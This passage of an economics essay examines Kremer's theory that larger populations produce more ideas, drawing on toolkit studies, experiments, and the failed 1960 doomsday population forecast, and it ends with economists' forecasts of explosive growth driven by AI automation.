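Adam Powell and two colleagues used a similar model in 2009 to explain why more elaborate tools and art appeared at different times in different parts of the world. They argued that each region developed them once its population was dense enough. Vaesen and colleagues reply that newer genetic estimates show Africa's population shrinking when they appeared there, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and Europe's at a historic low when they appeared in Europe. Genetic estimates of past population are unreliable, so this reply does more to remove the support for Powell's account than to refute it.

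### Toolkits in Oceania and elsewhere

Anthropologists have also compared living or recently recorded societies, which gives larger samples than a handful of landmasses. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups in Oceania at the time of Western contact. They counted the tools and the working parts in each. According to the science writer Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as sixteen. Islands with more people had more tools, and their tools had more parts on average. But in a sample of ten, a few cases, such as Hawaii with its 275,000 people, can strongly influence the result.

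Collard, Ruttle and colleagues repeated the test on 40 farming and herding groups from five parts of the world in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). Population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 percent of the variation in their total number of parts, with all three on logarithmic scales. Population remained the only significant predictor after they added rainfall and temperature, which indicate how likely food supplies are to fail.

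An earlier study by Collard's team found no effect of population among 20 groups of hunter-gatherers. The risk of losing food mattered instead, perhaps because people make more specialised tools when a failed hunt could leave them hungry. *Tool use as adaptation* reports similar evidence from North American hunter-gatherers of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries.

By 2016, Vaesen and colleagues had found eight studies that tested population alongside at least one other possible cause. Two of them, Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 food-producing groups, supported an effect of population. The other six did not, and four of those found a link only with environmental risk. The results differ mainly by how people got their food, so the count of six to two makes the disagreement look more one-sided than it is. Collard and colleagues suggest that population may matter only above a certain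 size, since the largest hunter-gatherer group in the data had about 12,000 people and many food-producing groups had far more. Small groups may also share information better.

Contact between groups could also explain part of the difference. Kline and Boyd argued that counting only a group's own members underestimates how many people it learns from. Collard and colleagues doubt this explanation, because they used the same kind of population figures for farmers and still found an effect. But the figures could be more misleading for hunter-gatherers if they exchanged ideas with outsiders more often than farmers did. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) simulates how contact changes the link between population and toolkits, and describes the existing evidence as mixed but stronger for food producers. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*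 (2023) distinguishes tools from traits such as folk tales, because a more complicated tale is not necessarily more useful and the complexity of tales may depend less on population.

These comparisons are a limited test of Kremer's theory because, in his model, a group's technology need not depend on its own size if it can exchange ideas with other groups. Collard's sample includes Korea, Okinawa and Vietnam, none of which was isolated. Finding no correlation between population size and technology among groups in contact therefore doesn't refute the theory, and finding a positive correlation doesn't show where the ideas came from.

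Population and technology can also be positively correlated for other reasons. Larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who can spend years learning one difficult craft. Vaesen and colleagues note that neither of the two supportive studies accounted for this. Better tools also produce more food, which allows a larger population. The Malthusian half of Kremer's model alone implies that groups with better technology should have more people, even if the additional people invent nothing.

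### Did technology raise population or income?

Ashraf and Galor tested the Malthusian half of the argument directly. If it holds, countries with better technology before the Industrial Revolution should have had denser populations, but not richer ones. Since a dense population might itself improve technology, a correlation between the two would not show which caused the other. They therefore measured technological advantage by the number of years since a country's people took up farming. As a further check, they used only the variation in those years that the number of domesticable species could explain.

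In a sample of 147 countries in 1500, those that had farmed for 1 percent longer had on average 1.09 percent more people per square kilometre, after allowing for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent. Using domesticable species to predict how long each country had farmed raised the estimate to 2.08 percent, in a smaller sample of 96 countries. Land that was 1 percent more productive supported about 0.58 percent more people.

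The data on income per person cover only about 30 countries. The table shows the change associated with 1 percent more years of farming in those countries, with standard errors in brackets.

| Year | Countries | Population density (percent) | Income per person (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 29 | 1.01 (0.48) | 0.11 (0.07) |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 (0.36) | 0.07 (0.05) |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 (0.59) | 0.16 (0.14) |

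The effect on density was roughly ten times as large as the effect on income, and none of the income effects was statistically significant. Ashraf and Galor also found that countries whose technology improved more between 1000 BCE and 1 CE had faster population growth over the next thousand years, with little difference in income. This evidence, which predates the industrial era, supports Kremer's use of population as a gauge of technology over long periods.

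The income result is less certain than the density result. The data for 1500 cover 31 countries and are compatible with an income effect of up to about 0.4 percent, which would mean people kept a noticeable part of the gains from technology. When Ashraf and Galor gave populous countries more weight, the estimates rose to between 0.14 and 0.29 percent, and the estimate for the year 1000 came close to statistical significance.

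Ashraf and Galor's sources are another concern. The population figures come from an atlas by McEvedy and Jones, who sometimes inferred population from economic conditions, which could by itself create a link between technology and density. The income figures come from Maddison. If he had filled gaps by assuming that premodern incomes were all similar, technology would seem to have no effect on them, but he denied doing this. The density result held when Ashraf and Galor used Maddison's population figures, but his early figures draw heavily on the same atlas.

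This test shows that technology increased population, but even with perfect data it would not show the other half of the theory, that the larger population then improved technology faster.

### Experiments on group size

In an experiment, researchers choose the size of each group, so better technology can't be the reason a group is larger. Maxime Derex and his colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in *Nature* in 2013. They had male students build tools in a computer game, in groups of 2 to 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 students took part, and larger groups developed more complex and effective tools.

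Andersson and Read soon disputed this result in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014). They reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the conclusion depends on the level of analysis. A group can preserve a difficult design because one member builds it well, even if its average member does badly. For the growth of technology, the survival of a good design matters more than average performance, as long as others can eventually learn it. Still, these data are weak evidence for a general law because they can support opposite conclusions.

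Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues tested how the number of people each learner could observe affected progress on difficult tasks, such as tying complex knots, passed down a chain of participants. In some chains, each newcomer learned from one person in the previous generation, while in others, five newcomers could all watch five people. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022), a review, reports markedly greater progress in the chains with five.

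An experiment with paper planes produced the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants could learn from one, two or four earlier planes and their makers. With more makers, the planes varied more and the best available plane was better. Yet of these three conditions, flight distance improved over the generations only when participants learned from a single maker, and by about as much as when people worked alone. Further analysis suggested that participants had trouble choosing what to copy because they couldn't keep several designs in mind.

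The task may explain some of this disagreement. People who work alone can improve a paper plane by trial and error, but they may never discover a complex knot without seeing someone tie it. Henrich's model implies such a difference, because a small group can maintain easy skills. But the model also assumes that learners can identify the best performer and concentrate on copying them, and the participants with several planes apparently found this difficult.

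*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of laboratory methods, takes a more favourable view of the evidence as a whole. It reports that people are more likely to build on earlier improvements in larger or only partly connected groups. They also do better when they can teach one another or use language. All these experiments involve a handful of people for a short time, whereas Kremer's theory concerns millions of people over thousands of years. The experiments can show that seeing more designs sometimes helps people learn, but they can't measure how much an additional million people adds to the growth rate of technology.

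Models that contain only the number of people do not account for the benefit of partial connection. Derex and Boyd asked participants to develop a virtual cure for a virus, either by improving existing remedies or by combining different ones. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* reports that greater connectivity did not always produce more complex remedies. When everyone can see everyone else's work, they may all adopt the same early success and stop trying alternatives. Partly separate groups can follow different paths and combine their results later. Two worlds with the same population could therefore produce ideas at different rates, depending on how often their people met.

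## The end of the pattern after 1960

The growth rate of world population peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. It has since fallen by more than half, even though the population has nearly tripled. In Kremer's full model, this reversal happens because there is a limit to how fast people can multiply and because richer parents tend to have fewer children. It is harder to explain why income per person in the most advanced countries has grown at a steady rate rather than accelerating.

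### The 1960 forecast against the record

In Kremer's figures, world population grew by 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s. *World Population & Demographics*, from the statistics site GlobeChart, gives 0.84 percent for 2026. That is about 70 million people a year, roughly as many as in the 1960s, when the population was far smaller. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, at Kremer's 0.524 percentage points per billion people, today's population of 8.3 billion would be growing by about 4.3 percent a year.

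The table compares later figures with the formula that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted in 1960. The growth rates are averages from each date to the next.

| Date | Population on the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth on the formula (percent a year) | Actual growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
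| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | – | 0.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | – | – |

The last population figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

The historian Alan MacEachern says in *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993. The mathematician Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the blow-up date. Both dates make the formula look better than it was, because population's growth rate dropped below the formula's in the 1970s, some twenty years before the totals crossed. The crossing came so late because population was already 8 percent above the curve in 1960 and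 pulled further ahead over the following decade.

Demographers disliked the forecast from the start. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes the public health expert Harold Dorn, who predicted in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability." Others pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. On the curve, the doubling time is about half the time left before the blow-up date, so this objection rules out only the last year and a half. Birth rates set a much earlier limit. Few countries have ever had more than about 50 births a year per thousand people, so a population could hardly grow by more than 5 percent a year even if nobody died. The growth rate on the curve passes 5 percent in 2007. Hyperbolic population growth therefore had to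 end before the blow-up date, whatever happened to ideas, food or incomes.

Von Foerster probably knew this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the article with him and says the forecast was tongue-in-cheek, meant to show that a model with fixed rules fails when people can adapt. The 1960 article proposed one such adaptation, cutting the birth rate to about half, or just over two children per family, and mentioned heavier taxes on larger families as one suggested means. The birth rate is now slightly less than half of its 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, said that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, but the article did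 consider smaller families and expected them to require a control mechanism that would be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

The slowdown has also gone further than the United Nations expected. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports a central projection in which population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100.

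Some economists expect an earlier peak. A model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author puts it at 9.0 billion people in 2056, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a report on their paper by the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News). They estimate that women now have an average of 2.2 children or fewer, which is close to the level at which each generation only replaces itself.

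### A limit on how fast people can multiply

In Kremer's simple model, population immediately reaches whatever number technology can support. In his full model, it grows at a rate that depends on income per person. Very poor populations shrink because so many people die. At an income of ȳ, births match deaths. Above ȳ, population grows, and it grows faster as income rises, until income reaches a level Kremer calls y*. Beyond y*, population growth slows as income rises.

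Kremer draws on other economists to explain why fertility falls as incomes rise. Higher wages make the time parents spend on children more costly, especially as women's earnings rise. Parents also invest more in education, and the way money passes between generations changes. He cites surveys that found population growth rose with income for most of history, while fertility has fallen with income in recent times.

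Income stays level only if population grows fast enough to absorb every improvement in technology. With a land share of one third, technological progress of 0.2 percent a year requires population growth of 0.6 percent a year. People have enough surviving children for that only if their income is somewhat above ȳ. If a larger population later improved technology by 0.4 percent a year, population would have to grow by 1.2 percent, which would require a still higher income. Income therefore rises slowly even while the Malthusian constraint more or less holds.

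Population growth, however, peaks when income per person reaches y*. Once technology improves too quickly for even this peak rate of population growth to offset, income per person rises faster, passes y*, and population growth begins to fall.

A rough calculation puts this turning point close to the real one. At 0.524 points per billion people, the required growth rate reaches 2 percent at a population of 3.8 billion, which the world had in the early 1970s. But the match isn't independent support for the model, since the slope and the 2 percent maximum both come from the same record. The calculated date should also be somewhat too late. Population in the full model always lags behind what technology could support, so Kremer's regression underestimates the growth needed to keep income constant.

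### Kremer's diagram in words

The full model has one equation for population and another for technology. Kremer couldn't solve them exactly, so he drew a diagram with population on the horizontal axis and income per person on the vertical axis. Population grows when income is above the horizontal line at ȳ and shrinks when income is below it.

A curve starts at the left end of this line and lies above it everywhere else. On the curve, population growth exactly offsets technological progress, so income is constant. To the left of the curve, the population is small relative to its income and grows faster than its inventions can support, so income falls. To the right, there are enough inventors for technology to grow faster than population, and income rises.

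Wherever a society starts, it ends up in the region above the line and to the right of the curve. A small, rich population grows, and its income falls, until it crosses the curve. A population with an income below ȳ shrinks, leaving more land for each survivor, until income rises above the line. Once a society is in this region, its population and income both keep rising, and it can't leave.

Income must then eventually pass y*, because it could settle at a lower level only if technology improved just fast enough to feed the additional people. Kremer assumes that the scale exponent B is above 0, so additional people improve technology by more than it takes to feed them. The same assumption makes population growth accelerate.

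A maximum rate of reproduction is enough to end hyperbolic population growth, even if fertility doesn't fall. If population growth rose with income to 2 percent a year and then stayed there, population would grow exponentially, and further progress would raise incomes. The assumption that richer people have fewer children is needed only to explain why population growth then slowed.

The path of technology after the turning point depends on φ, the returns to past ideas. If φ is 1, progress continues to speed up as long as population grows. If φ is below 1, progress probably speeds up for a while, because the number of inventors grew earlier, and later settles at a rate proportional to population growth. Kremer also considers the possibility that population shrinks at high incomes, in which case population approaches zero in the long run, whatever the value of φ. If the decline continued at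 a steady rate, the equations would also imply a ceiling on technology, because all the people still to be born could add only a limited amount to it.

### Why the break was hard to detect in 1993

Kremer tested for the end of the pattern with only two observations from after it, the 1970s and the 1980s. On his graph, growth seemed to level off just before the 1970s. He used a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit the data significantly better than one. He found little evidence of a break in 1970 when he weighted periods by their length, but he did find evidence of one in the unweighted regression.

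The other tests also gave mixed results. Kremer extended the unweighted sample one period at a time and compared each new growth rate with the forecast from the earlier ones. The forecast errors stayed within or close to the expected range until 1960 and then moved outside it. A test that adds up these errors over the whole history showed no break. A version that adds up the squared errors did, but Kremer warned that the greater randomness of short periods might explain this result.

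The tests were inconclusive because growth in the 1980s was about 0.5 percentage points below his main regression line, while growth in the 1960s had been about 0.4 points above it. The weighted tests also allow for large variation in growth over periods as short as ten years, so a shortfall in a single decade counts as weak evidence. Growth is now 0.84 percent in a world of 8.3 billion people, about 3.5 points below the line, which is a large enough shortfall to be clear without a formal test.

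Kremer argued even then that the slowdown differed in kind from earlier departures from the trend. Wars, epidemics and tyranny had caused many of the earlier shortfalls, but population growth was now low because people had become richer. This argument, based on economic reasoning, turned out to be a better guide than his tests.

### The broken link between output and people

Rising output had stopped producing a matching rise in population well before 1960. From 1700 to 1820, world output grew by about 0.5 percent a year in Roodman's series, and population grew by about 0.4 percent in Kremer's, so most of the extra output supported extra people. From 1870 to 1913, output grew by 2.1 percent a year and population by only 0.8 percent. From 1950 to 1970, the rates were 4.9 and 1.9 percent. People were therefore already getting much richer several generations before population growth peaked.

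Some of the later population growth did not depend on higher incomes. Gibbs notes that by 1960 medicine, sanitation and better food production had rapidly reduced death rates in many parts of the world, while birth rates remained high. A vaccine is as nonrival as a method of ploughing, so this fits the broad claim that ideas support more people. But in Kremer's full model technology affects population growth only through income, whereas vaccines can save lives in a poor country without first making it richer.

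This unusual combination of low death rates and high birth rates gives some support to Birchenall, quoted on Slashdot, who called the failed forecast a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances." His criticism applies to the twentieth-century part of the curve, but it doesn't explain why growth was also faster in the eighteenth century than in the Middle Ages.

Since the demographic transition, additional output has mostly given people more goods and schooling instead of increasing the population. A larger population may still produce more ideas, so growth could accelerate again if output paid for more researchers in some other way, for example by running AI systems that do research.

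### Steady growth at the frontier

The broken link doesn't explain why productivity growth has not sped up at the technological frontier, the countries that already use the best methods and can't grow by copying others. World population has almost tripled since 1960, so under the simple research equation, technology should now be improving almost three times as fast. But productivity growth at the frontier stayed level or declined after the Second World War, which is why Jones put φ below 1.

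Kremer found this plausible but thought φ could still be exactly 1. He noted that growth rates had risen over the long run, and that the postwar stability might come from temporary conditions or problems in measuring technology. A rival good, such as a scarce resource, might also have replaced invention as the main limit on growth. These doubts were reasonable in 1993, but more than thirty years later, temporary conditions are a much weaker explanation.

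A φ slightly below 1 doesn't explain why technological progress hasn't sped up since 1960. With Kremer's exponents (φ = 0.4 for technology and ψ = 1.2 for population), population growth since 1960 would have increased research output about 3.4-fold. If technology improved by 2 percent a year, each further percentage gain would have become about 2.2 times as hard. Progress should therefore now be about 50 percent faster than in 1960. Including the growing share of people who work in research would make the predicted acceleration larger.

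The estimate by Bloom and colleagues, in which each 1 percent improvement makes the next one about 3.1 percent harder, removes the problem. Research effort must then grow by about 4.7 percent a year to keep technology improving by 1.5 percent. Population growth of 1 percent a year supplies only about a fifth of that increase, and the rest must come from putting a larger share of people and output into research. On this account, more people still produce more ideas, although each new idea requires more people than the last.

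The argument is partly circular, as Fort and colleagues imply in their objection, because Bloom and colleagues estimated φ from the same lack of acceleration that φ is meant to explain. But their separate figures for crops and computer chips also support the estimate.

Roodman's complaint that economists assume steady growth also applies to Jones's equation, which takes the growth of research effort as given. Population growth, schooling and research budgets all changed greatly over the twentieth century, so it would be a strange coincidence if together they had kept research effort growing at exactly the pace needed for steady growth.

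However, the coincidence doesn't have to be very exact. When 1−φ is 3.1, an extra percentage point of growth in research effort eventually adds only about 0.3 points to the growth of technology. Research effort could grow by 4 percent a year in one generation and 6 percent in another, and technology would still grow by between about 1.3 and 1.9 percent a year. Given the fluctuations caused by the wars and recessions of the last century, that would look like steady growth. With Kremer's exponents, the same change in research effort would eventually change the growth of technology by 4 points. The fact that ideas quickly become harder to find therefore explains why growth has been steady as well as why it hasn't accelerated.

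Jones's explanation implies that growth will slow severely once the share of people in research stops rising, because research effort can then grow only as fast as population. If population kept growing at today's 0.84 percent a year, technology would eventually improve by less than 0.3 percent a year. If population stopped growing, the rate of improvement would fall towards zero. The explanation therefore gives no reason to expect 2 percent growth to last, and the frontier countries have kept up that rate for little more than a century.

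### Prediction or repair

The end of the pattern supports Kremer's theory if the full model predicted it, but not if he added the necessary assumptions afterwards to save a failed equation. Both descriptions are partly true.

The levelling off can more fairly be called a prediction of the model. If population takes time to respond to income, accelerating technology must eventually grow faster than population. The model also correctly predicts that income growth picks up before population growth peaks, as it did in the nineteenth century. A theory in which population simply ran out of food would predict falling incomes at the end, and von Foerster's curve never levels off but rises to infinity.

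Kremer also predicted that population growth would decline because of higher incomes and lower fertility, rather than overpopulation or environmental collapse. At the time, the growth rate was only slightly below its peak, and his tests gave conflicting results on whether the pattern had changed. The growth rate has since fallen by more than half, while world income per person has risen.

But that success is weak evidence that people produce ideas. The assumption that fertility falls at high incomes came from studies of recent decades, and anyone who knew those studies could have made the same forecast without a theory of invention. The full model also has no numerical value for y*, and Kremer left a quantitative account of the demographic transition to future research. He could have drawn the same diagram if population growth had peaked at 1 percent in 1900 or at 3 percent in 2000.

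The recent decline in fertility doesn't fit a single income threshold well. According to 红星新闻, Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author find that fertility is still falling in 219 countries and territories and has clearly stabilised in none. Much of the recent decline has been in poor and middle-income countries and among people with little education, and fertility is falling fast even in sub-Saharan Africa. If y* were the same everywhere, poor countries should not have reached it yet. Either the threshold has dropped over time, or people are having smaller families for reasons the model leaves out, such as access to contraception and changing ideas about how many children to have.

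## From the historical models to forecasts of AI-driven growth

Population growth stopped accelerating once higher output no longer led to more people. Some forecasters argue that AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers and researchers. If AI systems can do the work of people, a growing economy can add workers and researchers by building more of these systems, whatever happens to the birth rate. Most of these forecasts concern explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30 percent, output doubles in less than three years. The equations behind the forecasts are close to Kremer's, but some of the arguments don't use the historical record.

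### Workers that investment can produce

According to Davidson, the historical loop between ideas, output and people broke in about 1880. If AI systems could replace people in production and research, more output would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

AI workers would differ from people in ways that could make the loop stronger. A human population can hardly grow by more than a few percent a year, whereas the number of AI workers depends on how quickly factories can make chips and power plants can supply the electricity to run them. People also consume most of what they produce, and in a Malthusian world additional workers ate the additional food. AI workers need only equipment and electricity, so the rest of their output is available for people to consume or invest.

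Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of arguments for and against, write output as:

Y = A·K^β

Here A is technology and K stands for everything that investment can increase, including machines, buildings and AI workers. The exponent β is the combined share of these inputs, so 1 − β is the share of inputs that stay fixed. Part of output pays for research, which improves technology according to the same research equation as before. Growth accelerates if:

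ψ/(1−φ) > 1 − β

This is the condition that applied to premodern populations, with AI workers and capital in place of people. If ψ is 1 and 1−φ is 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, the left side is 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

Suppose an economy doubles its machines, its AI workers and its research spending. The additional research eventually improves technology by 25 percent. If fixed inputs have a share of 0.1, technology has to improve by only 7 percent for output to double. Output more than doubles, which leaves more to invest per machine than before, so growth speeds up. If fixed inputs have a share of 0.4, technology has to improve by 32 percent for output to double. The 25 percent improvement is too small, so growth gradually slows.

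Human labour has been one of the fixed inputs since population stopped responding to output. Erdil and Besiroglu put labour's share at 0.7, which explains why growth has not accelerated in the modern economy even though output funds research.

| Economy | Inputs that output cannot increase | Their share | Growth if ψ/(1−φ) is 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, high estimate for land | Land | 0.33 | Almost constant |
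| Farming, low estimate for land | Land | 0.1 | Accelerates |
| Modern | Human labour, land | At least 0.7 | Does not accelerate |
| AI does nearly all work | Land, natural resources | 0.1 | Accelerates |
| People still do some essential work | Human labour, land, natural resources | 0.4 | Does not accelerate |

The figure of 0.32 already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so this difficulty alone does not rule out acceleration. Davidson considers whether it, rather than the fall in fertility, ended the historical acceleration. He thinks fertility was the main cause, because in several of the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had continued to respond to output. But he accepts that the difficulty of finding ideas could be the correct explanation.

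### How fast growth could become

The condition shows whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. Population in Kremer's simple model adjusts immediately, whereas an economy has to build AI workers out of each year's output, and this delay weakens the feedback. With a fixed share of 0.1 and constant shares of output going to investment and research, the equations give a scale exponent B of about 0.18 in the long run, compared with 0.69 in the Malthusian version, so output would have to grow about 45-fold for its growth rate to double. On that path, an economy growing at 3 percent a year would take about 165 years to reach 30 percent.

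Explosive growth within a few decades therefore requires a jump in the growth rate when AI workers become available. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the size of this jump with a model that has no technological progress at all. Workers and capital produce output, and people invest a fraction s of it in more capital and more AI workers. Output then grows by more than 30 percent a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

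They assumed that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, and that much computing power cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, the economy would have to invest about 20 percent of its output, in line with Western countries' saving rates.

The result is very sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations per second, at the high end of the estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000. The economy would then have to invest everything it produced to grow by 30 percent, and at a saving rate of 20 percent it would grow by only about 6 percent. But hardware prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, which would cut the cost by a factor of ten in a little over eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of robots and the likelihood that heavy demand would make chips more expensive. If equipment wore out at 30 percent a year,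 the required saving rate would double to 40 percent.

In this model, growth is explosive but exponential. It relies on cheap workers, not on more workers having more ideas, so the record of ancient population is not evidence for or against the model.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise a further objection to their own calculation. Doubling a population doubles the number of people who want food and houses, but if only the number of AI workers doubles, the same people have to want more or better things. They answer that most people are far poorer than the richest inhabitants of their own country. Raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times without any new technology, if there were enough resources. This answer seems right for housing, travel and medical care, but it would be less convincing after several more doublings.

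### What forecasters take from history

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether economics gave good reason to dismiss forecasts of very powerful AI this century. He found that it did not, but he had reservations about extrapolating from Roodman's model. The model assumes that more output leads to more people, so he trusts it for the period after 1880 only if AI replaces human workers. He is also unsure whether to trust it for earlier periods, because most papers on very long-run growth describe a single change around the Industrial Revolution. He thinks Kremer's isolated regions support gradual acceleration, while the model's underestimate of nineteenth-century growth supports a jump.

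He also objects that such models imply growth should already be about 7 percent a year. He built an alternative that keeps the historical tendency to accelerate but starts from the actual rate of about 3.5 percent. It moves the predicted explosive growth from the 2040s to the 2080s, and he gives this model more weight than Roodman's.

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 percent. He gets his lower limit of 10 percent by multiplying a chance of at least 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of at least one third that it then leads to explosive growth. He also considers stagnation quite plausible, because slower population growth will slow growth in the number of researchers. In a survey he cites, experts expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year to 2100, and every one of them thought it 90 percent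 likely that the average would stay below 5 percent. But the survey included growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI.

Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* considers how the argument would change if better data showed that growth had not accelerated gradually. The projection of infinite output this century would fail. Karnofsky would replace it with Hanson's growth modes, which also suggest a dramatic acceleration within about a century, although new modes might not follow the pattern of earlier ones. The theoretical case would remain because it comes from standard growth models, but he thinks it would be somewhat weaker without the historical example.

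Karnofsky also makes a more modest argument from history, that growth has been steady only recently and was far slower in the past. This is his reply to people who argue that AI-driven growth would break a long pattern of steady growth and therefore needs exceptionally strong evidence. His reply holds whether growth rose gradually or in jumps.

If the growth rate was roughly constant between 10,000 BCE and 1700, the theory would lose support from the longest period in which higher output reliably led to a larger population. But this would not refute the argument about AI, because the same equations can produce almost constant growth in a farming economy and accelerating growth once AI does nearly all the work. Even if the ancient data fit a hyperbola perfectly, that would not show that AI systems can replace researchers.

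Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. They use history mainly to choose between theories. In their view, a theory in which research drives growth explains why growth accelerated in premodern times, why it did not accelerate in the twentieth century, and why long-run growth has never been much faster than the fastest population growth. Economists knew these facts when they developed the theory, so the facts support it only moderately. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if institutions matter more than ideas, adding workers may not be enough.

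### Work that only people can do

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage of automation. In their model, production requires many tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. Davidson reports that automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily in this model. Growth stays higher only if automation continues or covers every task.

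The reason is the Baumol effect. As automation makes some tasks cheap, they account for less of total spending, and the tasks that are hard to improve account for more. These harder tasks then determine how quickly output can grow. This could explain why decades of automation have left both growth and labour's share of income fairly stable. It also means the share of fixed inputs may not fall as AI takes over tasks. If people do the only tasks that are still scarce, their share could stay well above 0.32 even when AI does most of the work.

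Erdil and Besiroglu reply that partial automation could still increase output enormously. Suppose that AI can do unlimited amounts of some tasks, and people move to the fraction f that it cannot do. Output then rises by a factor of:

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If people are left with a tenth of the tasks, ten times as many people can work on each one, so output rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5, the abundance of the other tasks also helps, and output rises 100-fold.

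| Fraction of tasks left to people | Rise in output if σ = 0 | Rise in output if σ = 0.5 | Longest period over which the second rise averages 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 5 years |
| 0.25 | 4-fold | 16-fold | 11 years |
| 0.1 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 18 years |

Growth would be explosive for a while and then subside if the change happened within these periods. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than their others. They took σ from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy, which range from 0.45 to 0.87, but the tasks left to people might be much harder to replace. The supply of AI work would also be limited. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force.

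### Nordhaus's tests

If AI were about to transform growth, some effect should already be visible in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus looked for one in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but he points out that this need not speed up the whole economy. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people need physical goods such as food. The effect on growth depends on whether information can replace these other inputs. If it can't, computing eventually becomes so cheap that further improvements hardly affect total output.

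One test, by Nordhaus, uses 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. When the price of a good fell relative to others, people bought more of it, but not enough to keep its share of spending from falling. If the price of computing halves and people buy 50 percent more, for example, they spend 25 percent less on it. If people responded more strongly, the goods that improve fastest would take up a growing share of spending and pull up overall growth, but only to the rate at which productivity improves in the information sector. Unlimited growth would require information to replace other inputs in production.

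The published version of the study has seven tests, which also cover wages, productivity and capital's share of income. According to Davidson, five gave no sign of an approaching acceleration. The other two showed movement in that direction, but so slow that the acceleration would arrive around 2100. As a result, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but not in the second half of the century. The tests are limited as evidence about the forecasts because they measure how well earlier computers replaced other inputs, using data that end around 2014, while the forecasts concern systems that would replace people much more completely. Anyone who expects explosive growth soon should therefore expect results like these to change well beforehand.

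### Thorstad on intelligence

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the stronger claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He separates this from claims about economic growth, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. Several of his arguments against it also apply to the growth claims.

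He uses the 1960 population forecast as a warning. Growth that looks hyperbolic for a time often slows, so a forecaster has to show that the causes of acceleration will persist. Supporters of the economic argument can answer that population growth slowed because fertility fell, which would not affect AI workers. But AI-driven growth might still run into a different limit.

Thorstad also argues that new ideas would become increasingly hard for AI researchers to find, since the difficulty depends on the problems and not on who works on them. His main example is computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up its progress only by hiring many more researchers. However, chips improved so much over the same period that Bloom and colleagues' draft puts their 1−φ at only 0.2. With ψ at 1, ψ/(1−φ) would be 5, far more than any plausible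 share of fixed inputs. Chip research is therefore a poor example of ideas getting harder to find quickly enough to prevent acceleration, although most other fields have done much worse.

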